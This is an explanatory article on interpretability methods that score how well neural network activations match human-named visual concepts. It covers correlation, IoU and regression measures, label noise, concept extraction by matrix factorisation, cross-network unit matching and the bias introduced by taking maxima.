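# Measuring how well human concepts match neural network activations: correlation and regression measures

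## What exactly is compared when a concept is matched to a network's activations?

Concept-match measures quantify how closely a neural network's activations follow a visual concept that people can name, such as "bird's tail" or "stripes". They belong to interpretability research, which studies what happens inside trained networks. A pathologist may want to know whether a tumour detector responds to the size of cell nuclei, and an engineer may want to find the parts of an image generator that produce horses in order to switch them off. Published measures differ considerably in their arithmetic, but nearly all start from two sets of numbers, the network's activations and scores for how strongly the concept is present in each picture.

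### The activation matrix and the concept scores

An image network is a stack of layers. The bottom layer takes in the pixels and outputs a set of numbers, each later layer takes in the previous layer's numbers and outputs another set, and the top layer outputs the answer (such as "blue jay"). An activation is one of these intermediate numbers, and a neuron is the spot in the layer that outputs it. Researchers often want something more general than a neuron, so *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses the term "unit" for anything in the network that gives a single number per input. A unit can be a neuron or a channel, which is a filter that the network applies across the whole image and whose outputs researchers average into one number. It can also be a direction, which is a weighted sum of many neurons' activations, or a feature of a sparse autoencoder, a small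 add-on network that rewrites a layer's activations as a long list of features with only a few active at a time.

The activation matrix A contains one layer's outputs for n images, with one row per image and one column per neuron. The rows may also stand for patches, small squares of an image, which makes sense when the concept is a tail and not a whole bird. There are two ways to get patch rows, and they give different numbers. A vision transformer, a network that divides its input into squares from the start, produces them all in a single pass. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, feed images of 224 by 224 pixels to a vision transformer called DINOv2 and get a 16 by 16 grid, so each image gives 256 rows of 768 numbers. However, the transformer's layers mix information between squares, so the row for a bit of sky can contain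 information about the bird next to it. The other way is to cut out the squares beforehand and run each through the network separately, so that nothing outside a square can influence its row.

The other ingredient is the list of concept scores, c, with one number per row of A in the same order. The scores may be ones and zeros, or fractions, or measurements such as an area. Take four patches from photographs of blue jays, with "tail" as the concept and made-up activations for two neurons:

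| Patch | c ("tail") | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tail against leaves | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Head | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Empty sky | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tail against sky | 1 | 3 | 0 |

The simplest measures compare one column of A with c, while others use all of A. Either way, the calculation doesn't use the images themselves. Oikarinen and colleagues showed that this is true of nearly all published ways of checking what a unit represents, including methods from 19 studies, some of which look very different from each other. In one common procedure, raters see the images on which a unit is most active and judge whether a proposed description fits. This measures the share of the unit's high activations that coincide with a 1 in c. Network Dissection, which David Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, takes the area where a unit is active and the area that annotators outlined, and divides their overlap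 by their combined area. A method for language models uses a second model to predict a unit's activations from a written description, then correlates these predictions, which serve as c, with the real activations. A researcher still has to choose the formula, the source of c, how finely to divide the inputs, and which inputs to use.

### Three claims that people rest on a score

A high score may lead someone to conclude that a single unit tracks the concept, meaning that its activation rises and falls with c. Neither neuron in the table quite does this for "tail". Neuron 1 is active on every patch with blue feathers, including the head, and neuron 2 is active only on the head.

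A different conclusion is that the layer contains the concept in linearly readable form, meaning that some weighted sum of its columns reproduces c. That is true here, since subtracting neuron 2 from neuron 1 gives the four patches 3, 0, 0 and 3, which is three times c. In practice, researchers find the weights by training a probe, a simple and usually linear model that predicts c from the rows of A. They call the direction that the weights define a concept activation vector, or CAV. A direction also counts as a unit, but the two claims differ in where the unit comes from. A neuron or a sparse autoencoder feature is defined without using c, whereas a probe's weights are fitted to c. With enough columns, a probe can fit almost any list, so its score is only meaningful on images kept out of the fitting.

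Mencattini and colleagues compared single sparse autoencoder features with linear probes on the same network. For each object class in a collection of annotated scenes, they picked the feature whose active patches best matched the class. With a common type of autoencoder, this feature reached on average about 57 per cent of the probe's F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls with both missed patches and false alarms. The average covers only classes that the probe handled well.

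A further claim is that the network uses the concept, meaning that its later layers and final answer depend on it. No formula applied to A and c can settle this. Two networks could be identical up to the layer under study, after which one uses the difference between neurons 1 and 2 and the other ignores it. Both would have the same A and c, and therefore the same scores. In *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023) report a version of this objection to probes: a probe is trained separately from the network, so it may pick up a correlation that the network does not rely on. Evidence of use has to come from an intervention, such as changing an activation and observing the effect on the answer.

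### Where the concept scores come from

The obvious way to get c is to ask people whether the concept is present in each image and record their answers, or the share of raters who said yes. Work on concepts relies heavily on CUB, a set of bird photographs that people labelled for attributes such as wing colour. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) found that the labels for individual photographs agreed with the labels earlier work assigned to whole species only about 82 to 84 per cent of the time. Dropping the answers that annotators were unsure of barely raised the agreement. When a species has a feature but the photograph's label lacks it, the bird's pose or an object in front of the bird typically hides the feature.

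Careless answers on single images are more or less random and mostly lower the score of a good match. Species labels repeat one answer for every photograph of a species, so a unit that only recognises the species can score well on its attributes, whether or not they are visible. Researchers can also pay online workers to label whatever concept they need. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) does this but warns that such labels may be much noisier than those that come with a dataset.

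Mencattini and colleagues point out that a label for a whole image also cannot show whether a unit responds to the object or to its surroundings. Segmentation masks solve this by marking the pixels that belong to the object. But a network's patches are larger than pixels, so researchers must decide how to score a patch that the object only partly covers. In *ESSI*, Baker (2026) looks for the features of an image generator that correspond to a named object, and counts a patch as the concept if more than half of its pixels lie in the mask. On the DINOv2 grid, where each patch is 14 pixels wide, that rule would miss a horizontal twig seven pixels thick, because the twig never covers more than half of any patch. It can miss other thin things, such as tails, for the same reason. Recording the covered fraction instead of a one or a zero would keep them. Patches on an object's edge are doubtful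 under any rule, and Mencattini and colleagues leave them out of one of their measures, along with patches that have no label.

A second source of error in Baker's masks is SAM 3, the model that makes them by outlining whatever object a text prompt names. When SAM 3 returns nothing for an image, every patch of that image enters the data as a negative example, so if it missed a horse, the horse's patches count as zeros.

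Some concepts are defined by a formula, so no one has to judge them. Graziani, Andrearczyk and Müller (2018), in *Regression Concept Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology*, studied a network that classifies patches of breast tissue as tumour or not. Pathologists grade such tissue partly by the size, shape and texture of its cell nuclei, so the researchers computed the average area of the nuclei in each patch, along with two measures of shape and three of texture. One texture measure was contrast, which is high where neighbouring pixels differ sharply in brightness. Such scores are graded, and raters can't disagree about them. But their quality still depends on the outlines of the nuclei, which came from human annotators, and on how well the formula fits the concept. Average area, for example, is only a proxy for what a pathologist means by abnormal nuclei.

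Graziani and colleagues then tried to predict each quantity from the network's activations. Most could be predicted from early layers onward. For the Euler number, which counts an object's pieces minus its holes, the quality of the fit averaged almost zero and varied widely between reruns, and they suspected that the direction they had found was random. A nucleus in one piece without holes always has an Euler number of one, so there may have been almost no variation to predict. A match can fail because of c as well as because of the network.

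Labelling thousands of images by hand for a new concept is slow, so researchers often use pseudo-labels from a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes three ways of producing them. The model can convert the image and the concept's name into lists of numbers and compute their similarity. A detector that accepts free text can draw a box around the thing named. A question-answering model can output yes or no when given the question "Is this concept present in the image?"

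*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) reports that a model's labels agreed with the human labels of CUB 74 per cent of the time when it judged one image at a time and 69 per cent when it judged a grid of images together, but notes that the human labels are very noisy. For *A Scene Language Model for Open-Vocabulary Scene Mapping* (2026), a person checked about 4,000 objects that a model had labelled and found 71.8 per cent correct, with 82 per cent correct for one source of images and 68 per cent for another. When error rates vary this much, a difference in score between two concepts or two datasets may partly reflect a difference in label quality.

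Random mistakes of this kind mostly lower the score, but mistakes shared by both lists can raise it. *ConceptScope* (2025) took the similarity that CLIP, a widely used vision-language model, computes between an image and a class name, treated it as the truth, and correlated it with sparse autoencoder features. Both lists therefore come from neural networks, which can make the same mistakes.

### Concepts extracted from the activations

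All these sources start with a concept and look for it in the network. Extraction instead starts with the activations, finds recurring patterns in them, and leaves naming them for later. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) developed a version based on image patches, and *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona, 2025) built on it. The newer method, RSVC, compares two networks by finding patterns in one and testing whether the other has them too.

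The procedure handles one class at a time. For "blue jay", it collects the images that the network classifies as blue jays, including mistakes, because the aim is to learn what the network treats as a blue jay rather than what the annotators did. It resizes each image to 224 by 224 pixels and cuts out 16 evenly spaced patches of 64 by 64 pixels. If the patches form a four-by-four grid, neighbouring patches overlap by about 11 pixels. A patch is more likely than the full image to contain only one thing, such as a tail or some sky.

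They then enlarge each patch to the network's usual input size and run it through the network. At an input size of 224 pixels, a bird's tail becomes three and a half times as long and as wide as in the original patch. Kondapaneni and colleagues argue that the responses to these patches are still meaningful because all the networks in their study had trained on random crops, so enlarged pieces of pictures resemble their training input. Fel and colleagues make the same argument, and they also wanted to avoid the artefacts introduced by an earlier technique, which cut objects out along their outlines and filled the rest of the frame with a fixed value. Cropping is unlikely to reveal features visible only at the scale of the whole bird, such as its posture.

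The layer's output for each patch is reduced to a single row of A. In ResNets, a family of convolutional networks, each channel outputs a grid of numbers, which is averaged to give one number per channel. For vision transformers, the row contains only the output for the class token, an extra slot where the network gathers information about the whole input. With 100 images, A has 1,600 rows, and for the last layer of ResNet-18, a small network, it has 512 columns.

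The next step replaces this table with two much smaller ones:

A ≈ UW

W has ten rows, one per concept, each as long as a row of A. Each row of W is a pattern of activation, and adding these patterns in different amounts approximates the rows of A. U has one row per patch and ten columns, and its entries are the amounts of each pattern in each patch. If pattern 1 goes with tails and pattern 2 with sky, a patch of tail against sky might be 2.1 times pattern 1 plus 0.8 times pattern 2, with almost nothing of the rest. An algorithm searches for the U and W that minimize the sum of squared differences between A and UW. Each column of U is then a list of concept scores, c, with one score per patch, obtained without anyone having to label the patches.

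Without further conditions, the singular value decomposition is the best solution in this sense. It is hard to interpret because it rebuilds each patch by adding some patterns and subtracting others. Non-negative matrix factorisation allows no negative numbers in either table, so patterns can only be added. A row of U then lists how much of each pattern a patch contains, and many of its entries tend to be zero. The non-negativity condition suits ResNets, whose layers end in an operation that turns every negative number into zero. Vision transformers also output negative activations, which two non-negative tables cannot reproduce. For them, Kondapaneni and colleagues use semi-non-negative factorisation, in which W may contain negative numbers but U may not, so a patch still cannot contain a negative amount of a pattern.

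The solution is generally not unique. Fel and colleagues note that the usual algorithm, which improves U and W in turn, reaches only a local optimum, so a second run from another starting point may produce somewhat different concepts.

To score new images, Kondapaneni and colleagues keep W fixed. For a new patch with activations a, they find the ten non-negative amounts u that minimize the squared difference between a and uW. With W fixed, this non-negative least squares problem has no misleading local optima. They need this step because two networks rarely label the same images as blue jays. They pool both sets of images, run them all through both networks and recompute U for each network, so that each row of U refers to the same patch in both. Without this alignment, they couldn't compare the columns by correlation or regression.

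UW is a drastic approximation of A. In the ResNet-18 example, A holds 819,200 numbers, while U and W together hold about 21,000. U leaves out whatever does not fit into ten patterns, so, as Kondapaneni and colleagues acknowledge, a concept may be present in the layer but missing from the extracted ones. Their reconstruction errors run from 176 for ResNet-18 to 1,651 for a large vision transformer, but these figures depend on the size of each network's activations, so they can't be used to rank the networks. When they tried 5, 10, 15 and 20 concepts per class, using more concepts reduced the error but also produced a disproportionate number that matched poorly in the other network. They settled on ten to balance error against computing time.

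Extraction also determines where one concept ends and the next begins. It may combine a dog's ears and snout into one concept for one network and split them for another, which lowers the match between the two even though both layers hold the same information. When a concept is unclear, Fel and colleagues take the 10% of patches on which it scores highest and factorise again at an earlier layer, where its parts may still be separate.

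### From extracted pattern to human concept

The factorisation returns ten numbered patterns without labels, so a person has to look at the patches with the highest scores in each column of U and try to see what they have in common. Lee and colleagues note that an earlier method, which forms its concepts by clustering image segments, also requires inspection by hand. Sometimes this is easy, as with the pattern for the tail of the blue jay in one of the networks that Kondapaneni and colleagues examined. But another network's pattern for rugby balls mixes the ball with players' arms, and a third's pattern for strawberries covers mixed fruit in general. In a network trained on birds, they could connect one pattern only loosely with sandy textures.

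Fel and colleagues tested whether people can see what the patches in an extracted concept have in common. They showed volunteers five patches from the same class, four from one concept and one from another, and asked for the odd one out. The 36 machine-learning experts found it 70 per cent of the time and the 37 lay people 61 per cent, where guessing would give 20. With the finer concepts from the second factorisation, the lay people reached 67 per cent; the experts' gain was too small to rule out chance. People clearly see some pattern in the concepts, but they missed the odd patch in three or four trials out of ten. Spotting the odd patch is also easier than naming what the others share, since someone may see that four patches belong together without being able to tell whether the shared feature is the tail, the colour blue or the edge of a feather.

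A name chosen from the top patches also depends on only a few of the hundreds or thousands of scores. Kondapaneni and colleagues warn that two concepts can share their top images even when their scores on the remaining images are entirely uncorrelated. A small reconstruction error does not show that the name is right either. Sparse autoencoders also learn to rebuild activations from a limited set of patterns, and *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) points out that measures of their structure do not directly test whether the features correspond to meaningful concepts. Mencattini and colleagues go further and argue that, when only a few features may be active at once, the set that best rebuilds the activations can contain single features that mix several concepts.

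A high score against a column of U is unsurprising if the activations come from the same network, because U was computed from A. A high score with a different network's activations is more interesting, because it means that two networks, perhaps of quite different design, respond similarly to the same patches. But both networks could be responding to the color blue rather than to tails. To show that the column matches the human concept "tail", someone has to mark which patches contain tails without looking at U, then compare those labels with the column.

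## What does correlation over image patches measure?

A common way to compare a unit's activations with a list of concept scores is the Pearson correlation, r, a number from -1 to 1 that says how nearly the two lists follow a straight-line relation. If aᵢ is the activation on patch i, cᵢ is the concept score of that patch, and ā and c̄ are the averages of the two lists, then

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(cᵢ − c̄) / √[Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(cᵢ − c̄)²]

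The top of the fraction grows when patches with above-average activations also have above-average concept scores. The bottom divides by the spread of both lists, which keeps r between -1 and 1. Suppose that six patches, two of which show a tail, give these numbers:

| Patch | Activation a | Label c | a − ā | c − c̄ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (tail) | 4 | 1 | 2.67 | 0.67 | 1.78 |
| 2 (tail) | 3 | 1 | 1.67 | 0.67 | 1.11 |
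| 3 | 0 | 0 | -1.33 | -0.33 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | -0.33 | -0.33 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | -1.33 | -0.33 | 0.44 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | -1.33 | -0.33 | 0.44 |

Before rounding, the products add up to 4.33. The squared deviations add up to 15.33 for the activations and 1.33 for the labels, so r = 4.33 / √(15.33 × 1.33) ≈ 0.96. The correlation is below 1 because the unit responds a little more to one tail than to the other, and responds weakly to a patch without a tail.

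Multiplying all the activations by ten and adding five leaves r at 0.96. This is convenient, since one neuron's activations may run up to 3 and another's up to 300. But it also means we can't tell from r whether the activations are good estimates of the scores themselves. A unit that gives 45 and 35 on the two tails, and 5 or 15 elsewhere, has the same r as the one in the table.

Pearson correlation can also miss a nonlinear relation. Suppose each score is the fraction of a patch that the tail covers, and a unit responds to the tail's edge. On six patches with scores of 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1, its activations might be 0, 0, 3, 3, 0 and 0. The scores fully determine these activations, but r is zero.

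A single very large activation causes a milder problem. If patch 1 gave 40 instead of 4, r would fall to 0.68, although the unit would still activate more on both tails than on anything else. Spearman correlation, which applies the same formula to ranks, is 0.88 either way. Kondapaneni and colleagues computed both Pearson and Spearman correlations in all their experiments and reported only Pearson because the results were so similar.

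### Matching units between two networks

The list c can also be the activations of a unit in another network. A high r then means that the two units respond to the same places in the same images. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) used correlation this way in *Convergent Learning* to test whether networks that start from different random weights learn the same features. They trained four copies of a network modelled on AlexNet, an early image classifier, on the large photograph collection ImageNet. All four reached almost the same accuracy, just under 59 per cent.

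They correlated the activations of every pair of channels in the same layer of two copies of the network, over all the validation images and all positions in the layer's output grid. They chose correlation because it doesn't depend on scale, and average activations varied considerably from channel to channel.

They then matched the channels in two ways. In best matching, each channel in the first network gets the channel in the second that correlates with it most, so several can share a partner. In one-to-one assignment, each channel gets a different partner, and an algorithm chooses the pairs that maximize the sum of the correlations. The sum from best matching is always at least as high, because it allows channels to share partners.

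In the first layer, the two methods agreed for most channels, and the correlations between paired channels ranged from about 0.3 to nearly 1. Where the methods disagreed, the one-to-one partner was often a much worse match. Li and colleagues suggest that one network may use six channels for something like human faces while the other uses five, which leaves the sixth channel with an almost unrelated partner.

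Good matches generally became rarer in later layers. The share of channels with no match above a correlation of 0.5 rose from 17 per cent in the first layer to 37 in the second, 63 in the third and 92 in the fourth, then fell to 75 in the fifth.

Some of these channels might have had partners that correlation couldn't detect, as with the edge unit above. Li and colleagues checked this with mutual information, which measures how much one activation reveals about another, whatever the shape of the relation. Seven of the eight best pairs in the first layer stayed the same, and they concluded that correlation was good enough. This is reassuring about the strong matches, but the pairs they show come from the first two layers, and most of the missing partners are in higher layers.

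Their second method can match one channel to several in the other network. It predicts each channel from a weighted sum of the other network's channels, with a lasso penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero. In the first layer, each prediction used an average of 4.7 of the 96 channels, and the penalty raised the prediction error from 0.170 to 0.235. In the second layer, each prediction used an average of 2.5 channels, and the error rose from 0.372 to 0.392.

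So a channel without a close counterpart may still correspond to a small group of channels. The results for the third to fifth layers were largely inconclusive. Even without a penalty, the error was between 0.43 and 0.49, not far below the roughly 0.5 produced by the heaviest penalty. Li and colleagues couldn't tell whether the features really differed or the fitting had failed.

Later papers disagree about how far single units match. *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (2018) looked for the smallest groups of neurons that match within a set tolerance, and found almost no single neurons or small groups that did, even near the input. Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025), in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, are more positive about single-unit matches in convolutional networks.

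Kapoor and colleagues replaced one network's neurons with random mixtures of them, which keeps all the information in the layer but changes what each neuron responds to. If the two networks' individual neurons had nothing special in common, one-to-one matching should work equally well after the mixing. For ResNet-18, the matching scores ranged across layers from 0.20 to 0.72 before mixing and from 0.15 to 0.58 after. For vision transformers, mixing made no detectable difference, so a neuron in one transformer is no more likely to have a counterpart in another than an arbitrary direction is.

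A stricter rule keeps only pairs in which each unit is among the other's best matches. *Rosetta Neurons* (2023) applied it to eight vision models, including image generators, and typically found around 50 shared concepts. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) extended this to vision models of up to 5 billion parameters. Larger models had more such pairs, but these made up a smaller share of all neurons. Untrained networks produced few pairs and showed no trend with size, which suggests that the rule removes most accidental matches. But the rule sets no minimum for r, so two units can be among each other's best matches and still be weakly correlated.

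### The best match between extracted concepts

Kondapaneni and colleagues apply best matching to extracted concepts instead of neurons. For each class they take 50 images of 16 patches each, so each network's coefficient matrix U has 800 rows and ten columns. They correlate every column of the first matrix with every column of the second, 100 correlations in all, and keep the highest one for each concept. This is the maximum concept similarity, or MCS:

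MCS(i) = maxⱼ r(column i of U₁, column j of U₂)

The mean maximum concept similarity, MMCS, averages the MCS over the ten concepts and over all the classes. The maximum depends on which network one starts from, so they do this in both directions and take the average of the two results. Here is an invented example with two concepts per network:

| | Network 2, concept A | Network 2, concept B |
|---|---|---|
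| Network 1, "tail" | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Network 1, "blue feathers" | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The highest values in the rows are 0.8 and 0.6, which average 0.7. The highest values in the columns are 0.8 and 0.2, which average 0.5. The MMCS is the mean of these two averages, 0.6. Both of network 1's concepts match concept A best, and neither matches concept B well.

The method's main advantage is speed. Comparing ResNet-18 with ResNet-50 at every selected pair of layers, for all 1,000 ImageNet classes, took about four hours on one graphics card. The regression that Kondapaneni and colleagues prefer for accuracy took two and a half hours for the last layer alone. They therefore use the MMCS to score every pair of layers, and show the scores in a grid with one network's layers as rows and the other's as columns.

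### What the layer maps look like

In all four comparisons, similarity is highest between early layers, falls gradually with depth, then rises slightly towards the end. Kondapaneni and colleagues take the rise as a sign that networks organise information more similarly as they get close to an answer.

When the two networks share a design, layers at similar relative depths tend to match. In the two ResNets, similarity is also higher at the end of each residual block (a group of layers whose input is added back to its output) than inside it. For a small vision transformer with 12 layers and a large one with 24, layers 4 to 9 of the small network resemble layers 5 to 20 of the large one, and the last layer of the small network resembles the last three of the large one.

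When two networks have different designs, their most similar layers are no longer at the same depth. Layers 0 to 25 of ResNet-50 are most similar to layers 0 to 3 of the small transformer, which agrees with earlier findings that a transformer reaches a comparable stage in fewer layers.

The remaining pair, DINO and MAE, are vision transformers of the same size that differ in how they were pretrained. DINO learns to give matching outputs for different views of an image, and MAE learns to fill in hidden parts of an image. Kondapaneni and colleagues trained both further on labelled bird photographs. The first three layers of DINO are very similar to the first eight of MAE, but the similarity drops considerably in DINO's later layers. A second training run on the birds with a different random seed gave much the same similarity map.

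This divergence seems more likely to come from the difference between the two pretraining tasks than from the difference between supervised and self-supervised training. Kondapaneni and colleagues suggest the latter as a possible cause and say that it needs more research, but it doesn't fit well because neither network used labels in pretraining and both used the same labels afterwards.

The factorisation is run separately at each layer, so some of the decline with depth could come from less consistent extraction at deeper layers rather than from the networks themselves. One could check this by factorising the same layer twice from different starting points and computing the MMCS between the two results, which would show how high the score can go when the network is unchanged. Kapoor and colleagues compared neurons directly, without extracting concepts, and also found that similarity falls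 with depth, which gives the decline some independent support.

### Is the best match a lower bound?

Kondapaneni and colleagues call the MCS a "noisy lower bound" on concept similarity, because extraction can lower the score for a concept that both networks have. If extraction produces one concept for a dog's ears and snout in one network but two separate concepts in the other, neither of the two correlates strongly with the joint concept, so the best match falls. Extraction may also leave a concept out of the ten columns. A low MCS therefore doesn't show that the other network lacks the concept.

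Regression avoids part of this problem by predicting a concept from all of the other network's activations instead of from one extracted column. Kondapaneni and colleagues compared the correlation and regression scores at the second-to-last layer of four pairs of networks. They used the same images for both and scored each regression on patches that it hadn't been fitted to. The two scores rose and fell together. The regression score was higher for most concepts but not all, so the correlation score isn't a true lower bound on it.

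Regression can be expected to correlate better with the target than a single extracted concept does, because ordinary least squares finds the weighted sum of a layer's columns that correlates best with the target on the patches it was fitted to. If the extracted concept is also a weighted sum of those columns, it cannot correlate better on those patches.

The scores in the comparison don't meet these conditions. The extracted amounts can't be negative, so their relation to the activations isn't linear. The lasso penalty also moves the weights away from the least-squares solution. On new patches, a weighted sum that has partly fitted noise can do worse than a single column.

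Scoring the regression on the data used to fit it would restore part of the guarantee, but the regression would then score higher partly by chance. *Are Discoveries Spurious?* (Fan, Shao and Zhou, 2015) reports simulations in which the targets were unrelated to the available variables. The best correlation could still be very high, and it grew quickly with the number of variables combined.

Chance also affects the maximum, pushing the score up. Suppose a concept in one network has no counterpart in the other. The ten correlations then scatter around zero, and the MCS is the largest of them. If they are independent, all ten will be negative only about one time in a thousand, so the MCS is almost always above the true value of zero.

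The average best correlation expected by chance depends on how much independent information the patches hold. With ten candidates, it would be about 0.05 if all 800 patches were independent, and about 0.2 if the 16 patches from each image held no more information than one. This hardly matters for a best match of 0.8, but chance could account for all of a score of 0.2, and people look at low scores to learn what a network is missing. Correlating human labels for "tail" with 512 neurons, rather than ten candidates, roughly doubles both figures.

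Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, describe the same problem when researchers compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the most similar pair. The more pairs there are, the higher the maximum tends to be, even if the networks have nothing in common. The small and large transformers above have 288 pairs of layers, so picking the brightest square on their map adds a second search to the one over concepts.

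To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the images for one network and repeat the entire search, including taking the maximum, to measure the score it produces by chance. After this correction, much of the apparent convergence between image and language models disappeared, but the agreement about which inputs are each other's nearest neighbours remained. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) uses the same procedure.

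Differences in the number of candidates probably don't explain the main patterns in this section. In *Convergent Learning*, the fourth layer had 384 channels to search and the first had only 96, so good matches should have been easier to find by chance in the fourth, but they were much rarer there. In the layer maps, every concept has ten candidates at every depth.

Another way to correct the maximum is to subtract a baseline found by the same search. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, found each neuron's best match in a second language model, then its best match among random mixtures of that model's neurons, and took the difference. Of the 98,304 neurons in one model, 1,253 had a difference above 0.5, a threshold they admit is arbitrary. The subtraction removes more than chance matches, because the mixtures still carry the information in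 a layer's neurons. A large difference is therefore evidence that a neuron has a single counterpart in the other model. A neuron with a small difference may still respond to something that the other model represents across many neurons.

For extracted concepts, a simple safeguard is to choose the best column on some images and compute its correlation on others. Any chance correlation that helped a column get chosen doesn't carry over to the new images, so the second correlation is a fair estimate of how well that column matches. The split has to be between whole images, since neighbouring patches can overlap. Kondapaneni and colleagues chose and scored their matches on the same 800 patches.

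Kapoor and colleagues did use separate images when they matched neurons, and linear regression scored higher than one-to-one matching in every layer they report. But their scores are averages over many neurons, so they suggest that the lower bound tends to hold for whole layers but can't rule out exceptions for single concepts.

Two networks can differ even when the high score between them is well founded. *Representational Difference Explanations* (Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona, 2025) compares two versions of a small network trained on handwritten 3s, 5s and 8s, an early one that was 94 per cent accurate and a final one that reached 98 per cent. The three concepts extracted from each version had effectively the same top images. The differences were in the smaller, noisier coefficients, on images about which the early version was less confident. Pearson correlation gives these coefficients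 little weight compared with the large ones, so the two versions could correlate almost perfectly on every concept while still differing on the digits that one of them gets wrong.

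## Can the score tell the right concept from one too broad or too narrow?

A unit that responds to cats and dogs can easily get the label "dog", which is too narrow, or "animal", which is too broad, because either label fits many of the pictures that activate it. A useful score should be highest for "pet" and lower for the other two, but many common scores don't meet this standard.

### Scores that count agreements

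The simplest scores turn activations into ones and zeros. The researcher picks a threshold, such as the top 1 per cent of a unit's activations, and treats the unit as active on the inputs above it. If c also consists of ones and zeros, every input falls into one of four groups: the unit is active and the label is 1 ("both"), only the unit is active ("unit only"), only the label is 1 ("label only"), or neither.

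| Score | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | both / (both + unit only) | Share of active inputs that have the label |
| Precision | both / (both + label only) | Share of labelled inputs on which the unit is active |
| Intersection over union (IoU) | both / (both + unit only + label only) | Overlap divided by combined size |
| F1 | 2 × both / (2 × both + unit only + label only) | Harmonic mean of recall and precision |
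| Accuracy | (both + neither) / all inputs | Share of inputs on which unit and label agree |

These definitions follow Oikarinen and colleagues, who treat the unit's activity as the truth and the label as a prediction of it. Papers that treat the label as the truth swap the names recall and precision. F1 equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so F1 and IoU always rank concepts in the same order.

Other scores keep more of the original values. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen active input has a higher concept score than a randomly chosen inactive one, with ties counting half. Inverse AUC is the probability that a random input with the concept activates the unit more than a random input without it. AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall, computed by gradually lowering a cut-off on the concept scores. The mean activation difference is the unit's average activation on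 inputs with the concept minus its average on the rest.

Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate the problem with six pictures: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A "pets" unit is active on the first three. The table shows their scores for four possible names for the unit, and the Pearson correlation computed from the same ones and zeros.

| Name | Recall | Precision | IoU | Pearson |
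|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | undefined |

Recall is perfect for both "pet" and "animal", and precision is perfect for "dog" and "cat". Only IoU and Pearson give the top score to "pet" alone. Pearson is undefined for "animal" because all six pictures show animals, so the label never varies. If we add a picture of a car, on which the unit is inactive, "animal" gets a correlation of 0.35. Correlation can rule out a concept that is too broad only if some of the inputs lack that concept.

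### Network Dissection

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) introduced IoU to this field in *Network Dissection*. They combined five image collections into one, called Broden, with labels for 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes. Most of the labels mark individual pixels. For each channel, they set the threshold so that only 0.5 per cent of its activations, across all positions in all images, exceeded it. They then enlarged the channel's grid of activations to the size of the image and computed the IoU between the active area and the labelled area over the whole dataset. If the IoU was above 0.04, they called the channel a detector for the concept. If several concepts qualified, they kept the one with the highest IoU.

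*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises this cut-off as surprisingly low and unexplained. Two regions of equal size have an IoU of 0.04 when only about 8 per cent of each overlaps the other. The threshold on activations partly explains such low values. If a concept covers 5 per cent of the pixels and the channel is active on 0.5 per cent, the IoU can't exceed 0.1, even when every active pixel lies on the concept.

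Bau and colleagues report that using IoU cut-offs other than 0.04 changes the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks. When they replaced the 256 channels of one layer with random mixtures of them, the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80 per cent. An IoU above 0.04 is therefore informative about a channel, since arbitrary directions reach it much less often. But it's weak evidence that the channel responds to the whole concept and nothing else.

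People also rated the names against each channel's most active images. In the last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71 per cent of the automatic names, compared with 91 per cent of names written by people. In the first layer, the figures were 37 and 82 per cent. This check roughly measures recall, so a name that was too broad would pass it.

### Removing half the labels, or doubling them

Oikarinen and colleagues turned the pets example into two general tests. The missing-labels test starts with labels that fit a unit and changes each 1 to a 0 with probability one half, which imitates a concept that is too narrow. The extra-labels test changes random 0s to 1s until there are about twice as many 1s, which imitates a concept that is too broad. A good score should fall in both tests. They rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1 and counted only falls larger than 0.001.

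They tested 18 scores in eight settings, which included final-layer and hidden units of image classifiers, units and linear probes trained to detect bird attributes, and output units of two language models. They also simulated ideal units, whose activations equal the labels, for concepts present in as many as half of the inputs or as few as one in 10,000. A score passed if it fell in more than 90 per cent of cases in every column below.

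| Score | Labels removed, real units | Labels removed, ideal units | Labels added, real units | Labels added, ideal units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Cosine similarity | 99% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| AUPRC | 96% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| F1 | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| IoU | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Inverse AUPRC | 99% | 100% | 96% | 90% |
| WPMI | 96% | 100% | 59% | 100% |
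| Recall | 99% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 100% | 54% | 60% |
| AUC | 95% | 100% | 59% | 60% |
| Pearson, top-and-random | 88% | 100% | 60% | 44% |
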